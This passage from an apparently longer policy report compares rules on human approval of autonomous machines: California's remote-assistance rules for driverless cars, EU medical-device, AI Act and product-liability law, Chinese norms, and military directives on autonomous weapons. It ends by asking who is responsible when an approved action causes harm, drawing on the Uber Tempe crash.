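No regime sets a comparable figure for human approval, and people would fall far short of such a figure. Suppose an approver answers 100 requests an hour, one in 1,000 plans is bad, and the approver misses 20% of the bad ones. The approver would then miss one bad plan every 50 hours. Even if only one in 100 missed plans would hurt somebody, dangerous misses would be about 200 times as frequent as performance level d allows. This is a good reason to add human approval to the mandatory stops rather than substitute it for any of them.

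ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is easiest to apply to a fixed factory arm. It excludes the hazards of movement when an arm rides on a driverless industrial truck. A mobile robot like the one Qin and colleagues simulated would probably need one standard for its arm and another for its wheels, and somebody would have to work out what happens when both move at once.

### Driverless cars in the United States

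In the United States, states issue operating permits for driverless cars and license the people who help the cars. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, deals mainly with vehicle defects, recalls and crash reports, so much of the law on remote assistance comes from the states. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that these rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it can't manage a situation, and can also give it a new goal or tell it to fall back to a safe condition. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was a remote assistant.

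Assistants need a driver's licence and training, and they must be able to immobilize the car and follow instructions from first responders. A foreign licence counts, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can do the work. The California DMV's final rules extend the requirements for both jobs from test vehicles to vehicles in commercial service.

The rules specify who may respond to a car's request for help in more detail than how well they must do it. The Assembly's summary mentions no test of assistants' accuracy and no limit on how many cars each may serve. The 30-second limit for answering calls applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from cars waiting at a junction. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although ordinary taxi drivers must take a long break after 12 hours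 of driving in a day.

Companies must now report "immobilizations", but a stop in an active lane counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes until an assistant answers, and then drives off by itself, apparently doesn't count. In San Francisco's blackout there were 1,593 stoppages, but people retrieved only about 63 cars by hand. A regulator who relied on these reports might therefore learn of only about 4% of the stoppages.

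The permit is the most complete permission in the Californian system. It specifies the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the cars may drive, and the state can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours without revoking the permit. Before April 2026, the state could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's robotaxis began blocking emergency crews in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet.

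One rule also covers material changes. The Assembly's paper gives a minimum of 50,000 miles of testing with a driver on board before a company can test ordinary cars without one. The January 2026 draft in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) required 25,000 miles before a company could modify an existing driverless permit. For heavy trucks, the minimums were 500,000 miles for a new permit and 250,000 for a modification. A change thus needed about half as much new testing as a new permit. The exact ratio is arbitrary, but requiring some new testing for a material change is a good principle, and a hospital could apply it when a delivery robot gets a new planner or moves to a new ward.

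### Medical devices and consent

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to define what a device is for and to show that it is safe and works for that purpose. For riskier devices, an independent body checks the evidence. A surgical robot can meet these requirements without a surgeon approving each movement. The researchers themselves chose to have a person approve every firing of STAR's needle in the pig operations.

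Article 14 will apply more directly to medical robots than to factory robots, because the 2026 amendment removed only machinery from its direct application. From August 2028, a surgical robot with high-risk AI will need an overseer who can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state. However, the Commission has until August 2027 to identify requirements that existing product law covers equally well, and it may limit those requirements.

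Patient consent is a separate question. The device regulation's rules on informed consent concern clinical studies, and national medical law covers ordinary treatment. Haklidir looked for consent in four EU laws and found the most developed version in the GDPR, the data protection law, which requires consent to be specific and informed and lets people withdraw it at any time. Because the GDPR governs data, it doesn't give residents a way to stop a care robot from lifting them. Withdrawing consent may stop the robot from recording their pulse, though the law has an exception for protecting someone's life.

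Haklidir concludes that none of the four laws compared deals with consent passing from one robot to another. That is true of those laws, but it slightly overstates the gap. In most countries, handling a competent adult against their will is already unlawful, and a care home is unlikely to get around this by having a robot do it. But nothing in existing law makes the third robot in a chain check for consent before it touches someone.

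### China

China makes many of the world's humanoids, so its rules will affect robots elsewhere. As Haklidir notes, China's personal information law covers consent to the use of data but not delegation between robots. Ethical norms issued by a government expert committee in 2021 give people the right to leave an interaction with an AI system at any time and to stop the system. In 2024, industry bodies in Shanghai issued guidelines for humanoids that call for risk warnings and emergency response systems. Neither document is binding, and both are closer to Article 14 than to a requirement that people approve individual actions.

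### The use of force

With weapons, people seriously debate whether the law should require a person to approve every action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, does not require such approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before the military fields them.

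The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This rule covers when an approval expires and what happens when plans change more clearly than anything in the five civilian regimes above.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter international rules in 2021. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and any designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict the situations in which militaries may use them, for example to places without civilians, and require that a person can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. The limits on target, duration, area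 and scale closely match the object, time window, route and number of uses in robot 7's permission.

A limit on how long a weapon stays active also makes the commander's judgment easier. Suppose a commander checks that an area is free of civilians and then releases a weapon over it. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach the area from about 4 kilometres away in five minutes, or from 25 kilometres away in half an hour. If the weapon stayed active for the full half hour, the commander would have to account for traffic across a region the size of a large city.

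The case for approving each attack starts with the fact that targets can change quickly and a killing can't be undone. A truck carrying soldiers may be carrying prisoners an hour later. The laws of war require people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An approval given that morning doesn't meet this requirement by itself. Many people also think that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes, because someone ought to bear the moral burden of the decision.

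Those who favour judgment in advance reply that commanders already work this way, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't approve each shell. Some incoming attacks are also too fast for a person to approve each response. A missile that a ship detects 10 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 33 seconds, and several may come at once. An enemy can also jam the radio link, which makes a weapon that needs approval useless. Above all, they argue, a planner with a day to study the target, the area and the risks to civilians may exercise more judgment than an operator who has ten seconds to look at a blurred picture.

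The evidence on human reviewers supports part of that reply. A decision made in advance can resemble the engineers' slow review of a Mars drive, while approval under fire looks more like the one-word answer in Austin. Deciding in advance seems easiest to defend when the target is distinctive and nobody else is nearby, as with missiles over open sea. It is much harder to defend in a town, where the facts behind the approval can change within minutes. If the reviewer there is poor, it may be better to attack more slowly or not at all, as with the robot that lifts residents.

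Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a UN expert group that meets in Geneva.

### Who answers for an approved action?

If a nurse approves a delivery and a robot brings the wrong tablets, a patient who is harmed could blame the manufacturer, the hospital or the nurse.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from the manufacturer. It covers software and AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the nurse also made a mistake, the manufacturer still owes the patient the same amount, but may try to recover some of it from the hospital. A court may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault. A resident who approves a robot's plan for their own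 bath could therefore receive less compensation than one whose nurse approved it, which is a reason not to ask residents to approve things they can't judge.

Haklidir points out that the directive applies only after someone has been hurt, and that its idea of a defect fits some robot failures poorly. For example, if three robots each interpret "daily care" a little too broadly, the patient may be unable to identify a defective one.

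The hospital will often be liable too, since most legal systems hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. It may also have been negligent, for example by giving one nurse too many robots to supervise. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organizations that use such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's penalties fall on those organizations and on the companies that supply the systems, rather than on the employee who approved the action.

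California also treats the company as responsible for traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, but not to a remote assistant whose wrong answer caused the violation. (According to Inside Global Tech, this began in July 2026, though the Assembly's paper gives January.) The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the Assembly's paper points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. A human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

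Philosophers have worried for two decades that nobody will be responsible for what learning machines do. In Haklidir's summary of this debate, Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict such a machine, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four gaps: in blaming someone, getting a moral explanation from them, holding them to account in public, and giving them a duty to prevent harm. Danaher replied that a gap can sometimes be welcome because it spares people the burden of tragic choices.

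The person who approves an AI agent's action may often be the wrong one to hold responsible for it, even though their agreement seems to close the responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones". An operator with little control can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as part of a car's body crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

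The best-known example involves supervision rather than approval. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber's safety culture and its weak oversight of test drivers. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber was also at fault, because it had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

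Despite this worry, naming an approver helps make responsibility traceable. Without a name, the manufacturer can blame the hospital and the hospital can blame the software, leaving the patient with no one to hold responsible. People may also check more carefully when they have to sign. But a name alone shows only who approved the action. To find out who could have prevented the harm, an investigator also needs to know what went wrong before the approval.

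| What the record shows | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The screen clearly showed the wrong patient, and the nurse had time to read it | The nurse |
| The request said "deliver medicine" and showed no label | The manufacturer |
| It was the nurse's 140th request that shift, and the nurse had eight seconds to answer | The hospital |
| The nurse approved P1, and the robot took P2 | The manufacturer, or whoever labelled the package |
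| The nurse refused, and a manager overrode the refusal | The manager |

The law doesn't reliably preserve information about what an approver saw or how long they had to decide. Under the Machinery Regulation, some learning machines must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must be kept for one year. But these records are meant to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation, and they needn't include those details about the approval. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence under the Product Liability Directive, but this doesn't help if the company never recorded it.

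A hospital that records which nurse approved a robot's action should also record what the screen showed, how much time the nurse had, their workload, and whether they could refuse without getting into trouble. These records would protect a nurse who had no real chance to catch the mistake, and a nurse who simply didn't look would find it harder to blame the robot.
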